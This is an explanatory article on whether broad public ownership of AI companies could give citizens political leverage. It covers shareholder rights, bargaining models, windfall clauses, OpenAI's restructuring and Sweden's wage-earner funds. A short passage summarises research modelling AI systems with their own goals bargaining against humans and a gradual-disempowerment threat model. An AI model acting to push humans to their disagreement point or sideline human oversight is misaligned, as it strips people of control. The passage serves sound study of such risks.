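# Broad ownership of AI capital as a basis for political leverage

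## Shares, votes and the companies that own AI

Broad ownership of AI capital is the idea that most of a population, not just founders and wealthy investors, should own part of the companies that build and run artificial intelligence. "AI capital" covers the trained models, the chips and data centres that run them, and the companies that own them. Employers need people's labour, governments need taxes on their wages, and armies need soldiers, so people have long been able to ask for things in return. The idea comes from a worry that people will lose much of this leverage if AI systems come to do most of the work. Supporters hope that shares in AI companies could replace some of it.

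### What a share entitles its holder to

A company is a legal person that can own things, owe money and go to court in its own name. An AI company owns its data centres and models, and its shareholders own shares, which give them rights against the company and the people who run it. Someone with a tenth of the shares can't take a tenth of the computers or tell an engineer to switch a model off.

Two of these rights concern money and are called income rights. The first is the right to a dividend when the directors, whom the shareholders elect to oversee the company, decide to pay out some of the profit. Shareholders can rarely force them to, and a fast-growing company may pay nothing for years. The second is the right to sell the share, which is how many owners of technology stock make their money.

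The control rights are the vote and the right to information. Shareholders vote, usually with one vote per share, on who sits on the board and on a few large matters such as a merger. They don't normally vote on wages, prices or which model to release. A company on a stock exchange must publish its accounts and main risks, and many countries also let a shareholder with a good reason inspect some internal records. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to make such a disclosure when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (an initial public offering, or IPO). In that disclosure, which anyone can read, the company warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight mechanisms, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

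Finally, a shareholder can sue to enforce their own rights, for example if the company wrongly refused to count their vote. A shareholder can also sue on the company's behalf against directors who have enriched themselves at its expense. Any damages then normally go to the company, and the shareholder gains only through the value of the shares.

### How the rights come apart

If a company with 1,000 shares earns $100,000 in a year and its directors pay out $40,000, shareholders receive $40 a share. A teacher who owns 100 shares receives $4,000 and has 100 votes.

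Even in this simple case, board seats aren't necessarily divided in proportion to shares, as dividends are. Under the common rule, in which shareholders vote on each seat separately, whoever has 501 shares can fill every seat. The owners of the other 499 shares collect $19,960 of the $40,000 in dividends but may not fill any seats.

In a dual-class structure, some shares carry more votes than others. If the company's charter gives the founder's 100 shares ten votes each, the founder has 1,000 votes and everyone else together has 900, so the founder receives a tenth of the dividends but holds 52.6 per cent of the votes. A company can also sell shares with no vote. If 500 of the 1,000 shares are non-voting and the rest carry one vote each, the owners of the non-voting shares receive $20,000 a year in dividends, but 251 of the voting shares are enough to control the company.

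A shareholder can also have control with almost no financial stake. A golden share is a single share, or a tiny stake, that carries a veto over specified decisions. Its holder might collect $40 a year and still be able to stop the sale of the whole company. A warrant, by contrast, is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If a government holds a warrant for 50 shares at $500 and the price rises to $800, it can buy the shares, resell them and keep $15,000. Until it buys, it receives no dividends and cannot vote. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration has stakes in roughly 20 private companies through ordinary equity, warrants and golden shares (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

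Votes can also be separated from gains without changing the company's charter. Suppose a pension fund owns 300 of the 1,000 shares on behalf of 3,000 members. The members get the gains, but the fund's managers usually cast the 300 votes, which may well decide an election if the other owners are scattered and don't vote. An owner can also lend shares over the date when the company sets its list of voters. The borrower votes, passes any dividend on to the owner and returns the shares.

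A public ownership scheme can pay people without giving them any control. Alaska pays its residents a dividend from the returns on a public fund, but they get no shares to sell or votes to cast. Some people want public stakes in AI companies to work more like this. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state should hold its stake through a separate fund with its voting rights "capped or suspended", because a government that is at once a company's shareholder, customer and regulator has a conflict of interest. This is a serious reason to limit voting rights, but suspending them would remove what makes ownership valuable to anyone who wants it to give citizens influence over AI companies.

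### Labour share and capital share

Economists divide a country's income into two shares. The labour share goes to people for working, mostly as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share goes to people for owning things, as profit, interest and rent. The line between the two is blurry for the self-employed.

AI that replaces workers would move income from labour to capital. For example, a firm produces $1 million of value in a year. It pays six employees $100,000 each, and the remaining $400,000 goes to its owners and lenders, so the labour share is 60 per cent. The firm then replaces four employees with AI systems that cost $50,000 each. Its wage bill falls to $200,000, the AI company receives $200,000, and $600,000 is left for the firm's owners and lenders. If the AI company spends $50,000 of its $200,000 on its own staff and keeps the rest, labour gets $250,000 of the original million,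 and the capital share rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

That example holds a good deal still. Competition might force the firm to cut its prices, so that its customers get some of the gain, and the four workers might find other jobs. It also assumes that AI stands in for workers, and the direction of the whole effect turns on this assumption. In a standard textbook model the ratio of capital income to labour income is

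a × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, including the machines that run AI, L is the amount of labour, and a is a constant. The last term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily firms can swap one for the other. Start from a 40 per cent capital share and let capital per worker quadruple. With σ at 2, the ratio doubles and the capital share rises to 57 per cent. With σ at 0.5, the ratio falls to a quarter of what it was and the capital share drops to 14 per cent, because labour has become the scarce ingredient that all the new machinery needs. An AI system that can do a person's entire job is a close substitute for that person, which points to a σ above 1. A system that only makes the person faster may not be.

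A falling labour share does not have to mean falling pay. If total income triples while the labour share goes from 60 to 25 per cent, workers as a group earn a quarter more than before, though they account for a much smaller part of the economy.

### Who holds shares today

If income moves towards capital, it matters a great deal who owns the capital, and in the United States a small number of households own much of it. The richest 1 per cent held 50.9 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half of households held 0.6 per cent, according to Federal Reserve figures released in September and cited in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). wallstreet-online's *Reich gegen superreich* puts the holdings of the top 0.1 per cent at about $16.15 trillion and those of the bottom half at $370 billion.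 That is an average of about $118 million for each of the roughly 137,000 households in the top group and about $5,400 for each household in the bottom half.

The 40 per cent of households between the bottom half and the richest tenth own a smaller share of corporate equities and mutual funds than they did a generation ago. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), they held 17.2 per cent in 1989, 21.2 per cent at their peak in 2002 and 11.6 per cent at the start of 2026. The bottom half held 1.1 per cent in the Federal Reserve's June 2026 release, which leaves about 87 per cent for the richest tenth.

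That 1.1 per cent and September's 0.6 come from different releases, so comparing them does not show that the bottom half lost almost half its holdings in three months. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the Fed surveys households in detail only every three years, interpolates between surveys, and forecasts the quarters after the latest one. The small figures for the bottom half are therefore uncertain, but the concentration at the top is too large for this to matter much.

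A better objection is that these accounts count workplace pensions separately, and pensions are far more evenly spread. The richest 1 per cent hold only about 12 per cent of the money in defined-contribution plans, in which each worker builds up an individual pot. That total adds 10.6 per cent from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) to 1.2 per cent from its *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Including retirement accounts, 58 per cent of families owned some stock in 2022, against 21 per cent who owned shares directly, according to a Motley Fool article republished by KBEW 98 Country. By 2025 direct ownership had fallen to 19.0 per cent of families, with a typical holding of $30,000, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026).

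So ownership is broadest where people hold shares through a fund, and those are largely the people who don't cast the votes themselves.

Anthropic's listing shows how small a share of an AI company a broad public sale can give to ordinary people. The company offered 980 million of its roughly 13 billion shares and set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so the retail portion comes to between 1 and 2 per cent of Anthropic. After the listing, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet together held close to 30 per cent (Chong, *‘IPO and beyond’*), and the seven co-founders own about 10 per cent (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Singapore's state investment fund GIC has a stake similar in size to the retail portion, worth about $15 billion at the offer price,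 but the fund is the shareholder, and Singaporeans have an interest in Anthropic only through their government.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Few people had reason to argue about who should own the AI developers while they were small private companies. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, at $965 billion in May 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on 19 November, by Chong's account. The listing raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Proposals for public ownership also came quickly. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April to give citizens a stake in AI-driven growth. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill in June to put half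 the stock of the largest AI firms into a public fund, and President Trump said a few days later that the government might take stakes of its own.

A public stake in AI companies, whether bought or seized, could turn out to be worth much less than when it was acquired. Lichtenberg points to internal OpenAI documents that project losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Prospective buyers' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion a month later, after a sharp drop in technology stocks. If the companies do prosper and every citizen owns a share of them, would that share give its owner any power over what the companies do, or only money?

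## What political leverage is, and how it differs from income

Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to get a better outcome by credibly threatening to withhold or block something the other side needs. It is political when people use it to change decisions that affect everyone, such as a tax, a law or the release of a new AI model. Someone can have a good income without any leverage. A retired person on a comfortable pension gains nothing by threatening to stop collecting it, while train drivers with modest pay can gain a lot by striking.

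### Dividing 100 with and without a deal

Economists often analyse bargains with a theory that the mathematician John Nash began in 1950 with *The Bargaining Problem*. Two sides can produce something together if they agree on how to divide it. Each side's disagreement point is what it would have without a deal. The surplus, or what the deal adds, is the joint total minus both disagreement points. Nash derived a division from a few general assumptions. In the simplest case, where both sides bargain equally well and value each extra unit of money equally, each gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus.

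Suppose citizens and the owners of capital can produce 100 together. While the owners need workers, the citizens could get 20 without a deal, perhaps from small farms and family businesses, and the owners could get 10 from machines that nobody operates. A deal adds 70, which the two sides split equally, so the citizens end up with 20 + 35 = 55 and the owners with 10 + 35 = 45.

AI systems then take over nearly all the work. The owners can now produce 90 by themselves, and the citizens have nothing without a deal. The deal adds only 10, so the citizens get 5.

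Now suppose the citizens have a secure claim to 30 per cent of the companies' income, but no votes. If the talks fail, the companies still produce 90, of which 27 goes to the citizens and 63 to the owners. A deal still adds 10, and the citizens get half of that plus their 27, or 32. If the citizens instead have a veto that can stop production, and no income claim, neither side gets anything without a deal. The deal then adds the full 100, and the citizens get 50.

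| | Citizens without a deal | Owners without a deal | Citizens with a deal | What owners lose if citizens refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need labour | 20 | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Owners don't need labour | 0 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Citizens also have a 30 per cent income claim | 27 | 63 | 32 | 5 |
| Citizens have a veto and no income claim | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The income claim leaves the citizens more than six times better off, but if they refuse, the owners lose 5 with or without the claim.

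The difference between leverage and income matters most when people want something other than money. Suppose the citizens want the companies to hold back a dangerous product, which would cut the joint total from 100 to 80. Owners who need workers can still accept, because 80 is far more than the 30 that the two sides would have apart, and so can owners who face a veto. But owners who can produce 90 alone have no reason to agree unless someone pays them. Citizens without the income claim have nothing to offer. Citizens with it could pay, but they would give up at least 10 of their 27, because the owners would want at least the 63 they can have anyway, which leaves at most 17 of the 80.

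### What the numbers assume

The figure of 55 depends on the citizens bargaining as one. If the owners can play one group of workers off against another, each group may have to settle for little more than it would have without a deal.

The figure of 5 assumes that the owners don't care about the citizens and that no law makes the owners share. AI might also make the total much larger than 100. If every amount grew tenfold, the citizens would get 50, almost as much as when the owners needed them. But the owners would lose only 50 out of 950 if the citizens refused, so the citizens could be about as well off as before and have very little leverage.

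The figure of 32 depends above all on nobody being able to cancel the claim. If the owners, or a government that sides with them, can stop the payments when the citizens become troublesome, then the citizens get nothing without a deal and again only 5 with one. With an even chance of cancellation, they can expect 13.5 without a deal and 18.5 with one.

The figure of 50 assumes that the owners cannot move production elsewhere and that they believe the citizens would stop it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to bargains that involve threats, but a threat can be hard to believe if it would hurt the person who makes it. Citizens who would have nothing without a deal lose nothing by stopping production, but citizens who also draw 27 in dividends would lose all of it. If the owners think there is only an even chance that citizens without dividends would use the veto,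 the veto gets those citizens 27.5 instead of 50.

Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides bargain repeatedly than in Nash's one-off setting. A public fund that negotiates with the same companies every year might accept a loss once so that the companies take its next threat seriously.

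All four figures also depend on the surplus being split equally. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share, and people who need the money for rent are probably more risk-averse than the owners of an AI company. If the citizens won only a quarter of the surplus, they would get 29.5 with the income claim and 25 with the veto. The veto is worth more than the income claim only if citizens can win more than 30 per cent of the surplus.

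### Why institutions serve the people they need

Many people worry about AI because they think the owners' figure of 90 will come true for governments as well as companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because economies and states need people in order to work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour, taxes and military service has a reason to educate them and give them political rights, and it can't push its soldiers and police too far, because they might refuse an order.

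If AI systems do this work, governments have less reason to please anyone. In this account, that can happen without any AI system rebelling, because companies and governments hand over work that machines do better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind.

Kulveit and colleagues don't think ownership alone would prevent this. They describe a future in which people stay rich through capital, government redistribution or a universal basic income, but have less and less say over what the economy does. Redistribution through the state could even make people weaker, since they would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes, as in rentier states funded by oil.

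The argument has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that worsens the loss of influence and leave out the likelihood that people will notice, organize and fight back. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

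The point about voting is weaker than it looks, because Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that governments would have to take much notice of the results. Jedlička's stronger objection is that people could organize while employers and governments still need them, and use that leverage to secure something that lasts.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks people should try to remain necessary. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes AI that augments workers, letting them do things they couldn't do before, from AI that automates what they already do. Workers keep their bargaining power under augmentation because they remain indispensable, but automation makes them replaceable. In the trap, people without power have no way to improve their position.

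A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but Brynjolfsson points out that the recipients would have little power to stop anyone from cutting their share. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that countries open their markets and compensate the people who lost out, but the winners gained power and didn't pay the compensation. If he is right, the 27 in the example is much less secure than a legal claim to it would suggest.

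His remedy is to stop favouring automation. In 2021, for instance, the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Taxing both at the same rate would remove one reason to replace people, but it wouldn't keep them necessary if AI became better and cheaper at almost everything.

Brynjolfsson also cites an economic theory, developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore, in which the owner of a key asset has bargaining power over those who need it. Much of a worker's knowledge can't be taken away, but once it is in a machine, a company can own and copy it. In this theory, ownership matters because it includes the right to decide how the asset is used when a contract doesn't cover the question. Giving everyone shares in AI companies would not give them that right if the shares were non-voting.

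### When only one side needs the other

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine whether mutual gains will keep humans and AI systems on good terms. The model's two sides are humans and AI systems with their own goals. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other side is the people who control it, and the outcome may then depend on how much they care about everyone else.

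Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point (what it gets if there is no deal), which may be worse than what it had before the other side arrived. The citizens who went from 55 to 5 were still right to accept the deal, because refusing would have left them with nothing.

In Mohseni's model, humans get leverage either from what the AI side needs from them or from the costs they can impose on it. Let x be the share of resources that people need to be as well off as before AI. Let n be the fraction of its output that the AI side would lose without their help, and g the fraction that it would lose in a conflict with them. If the AI side doesn't care about people, an agreement can leave them better off than before only if

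x < n + g

Suppose people need 30 per cent of resources. If the AI side would lose 40 per cent of its output without them, an agreement that gives them this share is possible. If it would lose only 10 per cent, people would also have to be able to inflict a loss of more than 20 per cent in a conflict. This is likely to become harder as total output grows, because a strike or blockade of a given size then does less proportional damage. Even when an agreement is possible, a stronger bargainer may push people below their old standard of living.

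Mohseni acknowledges that the model assumes rather than derives that more capable AI will depend less on people. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, n may never fall to zero.

Another of its results is that if the AI side can get the same thing from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, something the other side needs and can't get elsewhere. Ten million scattered shareholders don't control one unless they vote together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and artists to bargain together over the material that AI companies train on. Individually they have little power to set a price, but together they might be able to withhold enough to affect it.

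Mohseni argues that people should secure binding promises early, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. Shares could be one such promise, if someone can still enforce shareholders' rights later.

### Property as protection against domination

The idea of spreading ownership in response to automation is much older than today's AI companies. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade asked what would happen if machines made output enormous but nearly all of it went to a few property owners. Taxes and benefits could raise other people's incomes, but Meade also wanted them to own property, because it gives a person security and bargaining strength against employers and public authorities. Someone who can live on savings for a while can turn down a bad offer.

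The philosopher John Rawls took up Meade's term "property-owning democracy". In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he contrasts it with welfare-state capitalism, which supports the poor but lets a small group own most of the productive property. Rawls objects that this group could control the economy and, indirectly, political life. A property-owning democracy would spread capital and education widely from the start, reducing the need to correct incomes afterwards. The aim is to prevent domination, in which some people live at the mercy of others who could harm them at will, even if those others are kind.

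This is a good argument against concentrated ownership, but it depends on employers needing workers. Meade's saver can hold out for a better offer only if someone wants to hire them. Rawls also counted skills and education among the assets to spread, but AI may make many of them less valuable.

### Income as a form of power

Some philosophers would object to separating income from power. Philippe Van Parijs, in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), defends an unconditional basic income on the grounds that freedom requires the means to do things as well as the right to do them. Karl Widerquist, in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), describes freedom as the power to say no. People who would lose food and shelter if they refused to work for others don't really have that power. A secure income can also help people organize by giving them money for lawyers and campaigns and time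 to go to meetings.

The bargaining example partly supports them. Citizens with a secure 27 can hold out, which might raise their share of the surplus from a quarter to a half. The ability to refuse is most valuable when the other side badly needs an agreement. The larger share is worth an extra 17.5 when the owners need labour and the surplus is 70, but only 2.5 when they don't and the surplus is 10.

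Money might still buy influence in other ways. Consumers could boycott a company, and Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of US output. But a boycott does less damage if AI companies come to sell mainly to other companies. People could also spend their dividends on election campaigns, but the owners of the other 70 per cent of AI capital could do the same, and would find it easier to coordinate because there are fewer of them. Income probably does more to strengthen leverage that people already have, such as votes that a government must respect, than to create leverage for people who have none.

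### Leverage over companies and over governments

People might want leverage over companies, to influence what they build, whom they employ and how they use their money in politics. Voting shares can provide this directly, because shareholders elect the directors. People might also want leverage over governments. Shares don't give their owners votes in parliament, but they could still help if a government came to depend on AI companies for its tax revenue, administration or weapons. Citizens who controlled those companies could then withhold something the government needed.

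Leverage over companies is unlikely to last without some leverage over governments, because governments write company law and can tax dividends or take people's shares. Leverage over governments depends less on leverage over companies, since a government that has to listen to its voters can regulate an AI company in which they own nothing. If a public fund holds the shares, citizens may also need influence over the government before they can use the voting rights.

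### Six conditions for a share to give leverage

People who obtain a stake and keep it can have an income from it even if they never vote. To get leverage from it, they need all of the following:

1. People obtain a stake. Someone has to give it to them, sell it to them or take it from the present owners.
2. The stake stays widely spread. If most people sell their shares to a few buyers, the votes go with them.
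3. The stake carries votes that count. A 30 per cent stake without votes gave the citizens 27 and nothing to block with, and even 30 per cent of the votes may not elect a single director.
4. Whoever casts the votes casts them for the holders. A fund manager or official who votes on people's behalf may want something different from what they want.
5. The holders are willing to use the votes against their own income. Otherwise the companies can safely ignore any threat that would cut dividends.
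6. The stake lasts. Companies can issue new shares or move their business into new companies, and governments can confiscate what people own, which is one reason to take seriously the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument against relying on capital.

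## How the public can acquire a stake: windfall clauses, share levies and gifts

Founders, employees, investors and other companies own almost all the shares in AI companies. Anyone with savings can buy some once a company lists on a stock exchange, but ordinary buyers got less than 2 per cent of Anthropic that way, and people without savings got nothing. For everyone to have a stake, companies must either choose to give one or be required to by law. How much political leverage that stake could bring depends on who gives what and when, who can cancel it, and whether it carries votes.

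### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a long report with the same title.

Under a windfall clause, a company would sign a contract to pay a distributor, which would spend the money for the general good. The rate would rise in steps, as income tax rates do, according to the company's pre-tax profits as a share of world output. The profit needed to reach each step would therefore rise as the world economy grew. O'Keefe and colleagues apply an illustrative schedule to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they take world output to be $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars).

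| Profits as a share of world output | Rate on profits in this band | Payment on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 per cent | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $24.12 billion on the next $2,412 billion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $464 billion on the last $2,320 billion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | Nothing, because profits don't reach this band |

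The company would owe $488.12 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profits. If the distributor shared this equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49 a year. The distributor could do more good by concentrating the money on people who had lost their work, and several companies might owe payments at once. But one company's windfall would not replace many wages.

The clause might also never raise any money. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20 per cent rate would start at profits of about $1.2 trillion a year, several times what any company has earned. A company could also become very powerful without large profits. OpenAI, for example, was expecting years of losses, and a company that makes a loss owes nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a clause could use the company's market value instead of its profits, because managers can't easily push market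 value down without angering shareholders. The company might then have to pay in a year when it had no profit.

Companies might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. They put the present cost of its promise at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (Discounting the payments at their rate of 10 per cent a year seems to give nearer $1 billion, which is still modest for a large technology company.)

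The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in the company's interests, but courts judge a decision by what directors could have known when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a company that size, but nobody could have known in 2005 that the options would be worth so much.

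This argument works only until a company can see a windfall coming. After that, the promise becomes expensive and the company's directors have less reason to make it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Mueller and Harack, 2021) models companies competing to develop powerful AI and finds that they rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after learning how capable their rivals are. But those companies are still competing, and one that has already won and owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a much stronger motive to get out.

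### Could a company escape its promise?

O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the clause even if the distributor gave nothing in return, because those courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. Shareholders who objected would have about three years from the signing to sue. The 2020 report also covers some of the obvious ways a company might try to get around the contract. Moving profits to a subsidiary would not work if the clause counted the profits of every subsidiary. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because a company can pay dividends only from what is left after allowing for its debts.

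A company might also try to avoid the clause by selling its AI system to a buyer that hasn't signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit. If the system is worth $3 trillion, the clause might leave shareholders only a third of that. It would also leave them only a third of a $3 trillion sale price, so they would gain nothing by selling.

That reply assumes both sides already know what the system is worth. Suppose instead that a company sells its system early, when it has a one-in-five chance of being worth $5 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing. A fair price would be $1 trillion. At today's world output, that price falls in the 1 per cent band, so the seller would owe about $9 billion and the buyer would owe nothing, however well the system turned out.

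*The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, describes a similar problem. If the buyer acted in good faith, an English court would not make the seller break its contract with the buyer, so the distributor could only ask for damages. It would then have to convince a judge that the company had been on track to earn 1 per cent of world output. The judge might dismiss this as "remote speculation" and award very little.

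The student also argues that a company could find it cheaper to break the promise than to keep it. Suppose a company that owes $488 billion refuses to pay. It has a 40 per cent chance of losing in court and having to pay in full, and it spends $2 billion on legal costs whether it wins or loses. Refusing then costs about $197 billion on average, $291 billion less than paying. The student recommends that the contract name experts to decide the amount of any damages, and that the distributor give something in return for the promise. A promise of shares might be easier to enforce than a promise of cash, because English courts regard some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. These are a student's conclusions about one legal system, and the student recommends consulting an experienced barrister.

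A well-drafted windfall clause won't help if the courts can't enforce it against the company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that any company that owed a large payment would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving those who distribute the money an ownership stake in the company, and access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation.

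The windfall clause gives the public no votes. O'Keefe and colleagues write that it shares the profits from AI but not control of it, and that if a company paid in shares, these should be non-voting. This avoids the legal problems of transferring large voting stakes, but the public must rely on a court to protect its income.

The public could have a claim on the fund that distributes a windfall without having a claim on the companies that pay into it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has been researching a fund of this kind, called a Windfall Trust, in which everyone born on earth would have a share.

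### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, made a commitment of this kind in 2019, when it created a for-profit company to raise money and limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI reportedly agreed later to let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times to more than 600 times within a decade.

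In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would replace its profit caps with ordinary stock. He argued that the caps had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate the most advanced AI, but not when there were many competitors. In September, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would keep control and receive equity worth more than $100 billion. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

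OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

The exchange was good for the foundation if OpenAI does fairly well and bad if it does spectacularly well. Suppose the caps had let investors collect $1 trillion in total before the foundation got anything. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1.2 trillion, the foundation would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion with a 26 per cent stake. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the caps, against $1.3 trillion from the stake plus whatever the warrant added. In this simplified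 version, the caps are better for the foundation once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. The real caps varied by investor and OpenAI never published them all, but the foundation clearly gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI does spectacularly well, which is the outcome windfall clauses are meant for.

OpenAI, its nonprofit and its investors negotiated the terms of the deal. The public was supposed to benefit but had no vote. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, obtained some conditions before letting the deal proceed. A promise isn't very secure if the company can renegotiate it before the windfall arrives and none of the negotiators loses personally when the public's share shrinks.

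### Sweden's levy in shares

Swedish unions openly sought power when they tried to acquire shares through law. Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the Swedish Trade Union Confederation (LO), had helped design a policy of equal pay for the same work across companies. Unions at the most profitable companies therefore asked for lower wages than they could have won, and shareholders kept the difference.

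In 1975 Meidner and his colleagues proposed that larger companies should issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits each year to union-run funds. LO adopted a version of the plan in 1976. No cash would leave the companies, so they could go on investing their profits. Individual workers wouldn't own the shares, and the dividends would buy more shares or pay for things such as training. The votes would go to the unions and their funds. Meidner told a union magazine that the aim was to take away the power that capitalists had through ownership.

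Let r be a company's yearly profit as a fraction of the value of its shares, and s the fraction of profits that it must issue as new shares. A company with 1,000 shares, a profit rate of 10 per cent and a levy of 20 per cent issues 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 new shares in the first year and 20.4 in the second. If it issues no other shares, the fund's portion of the company after n years is

1 − 1/(1 + s × r)^n

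This reaches a half when

n = ln 2 / ln(1 + s × r)

At a profit rate of 10 per cent, workers own half the company after about 35 years, when the fund holds 1,000 of the 2,000 shares. At 20 per cent it takes about 18 years, and at 5 per cent about 70.

Today's AI companies would change hands far more slowly, because investors pay so much for expected future profits. If a company worth $1.5 trillion earned $30 billion a year, a profit rate of only 2 per cent, the fund would need about 174 years to own half of it. A company that made a loss would issue nothing. A law could instead require companies to issue new shares worth 2 per cent of the existing ones every year, whatever their profits, which would bring the time back to 35 years. The law could also transfer the whole stake at once, as Senator Sanders's bill would.

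Even 35 years would have been a long time in Swedish politics, with elections every three years. The Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, lost power in 1976 after more than four decades in government. The funds were one issue in that election, although the party's support for nuclear power also cost it votes. The party's leaders had never been enthusiastic about the plan, and over the next few years they and LO weakened it.

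The version that parliament passed in December 1983 no longer required companies to issue shares to the unions. Five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds were to stop after 1990. Tens of thousands of people, many of them business owners, had marched against the funds in Stockholm that October. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse attacking the funds. The centre-right government that took office after the 1991 election abolished the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations.

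The failure of Meidner's original plan in Sweden suggests that a gradual levy is politically fragile. Existing owners keep most of their power for decades and know what they stand to lose, so they have the means and the motive to stop the levy. Workers had little reason to defend the plan, because none of them would personally have received a share. Giving shares to individuals might have won more support, but many would probably have sold them. Sweden never tried the original plan, so its failure isn't evidence of how well unions would have run companies.

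### Stakes that companies offer

In 2026 AI companies began offering stakes themselves. According to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April would hold assets linked to the growth of AI companies and distribute the benefits, including to people who don't own any stocks. As described, the plan would share income without giving citizens a vote in the companies.

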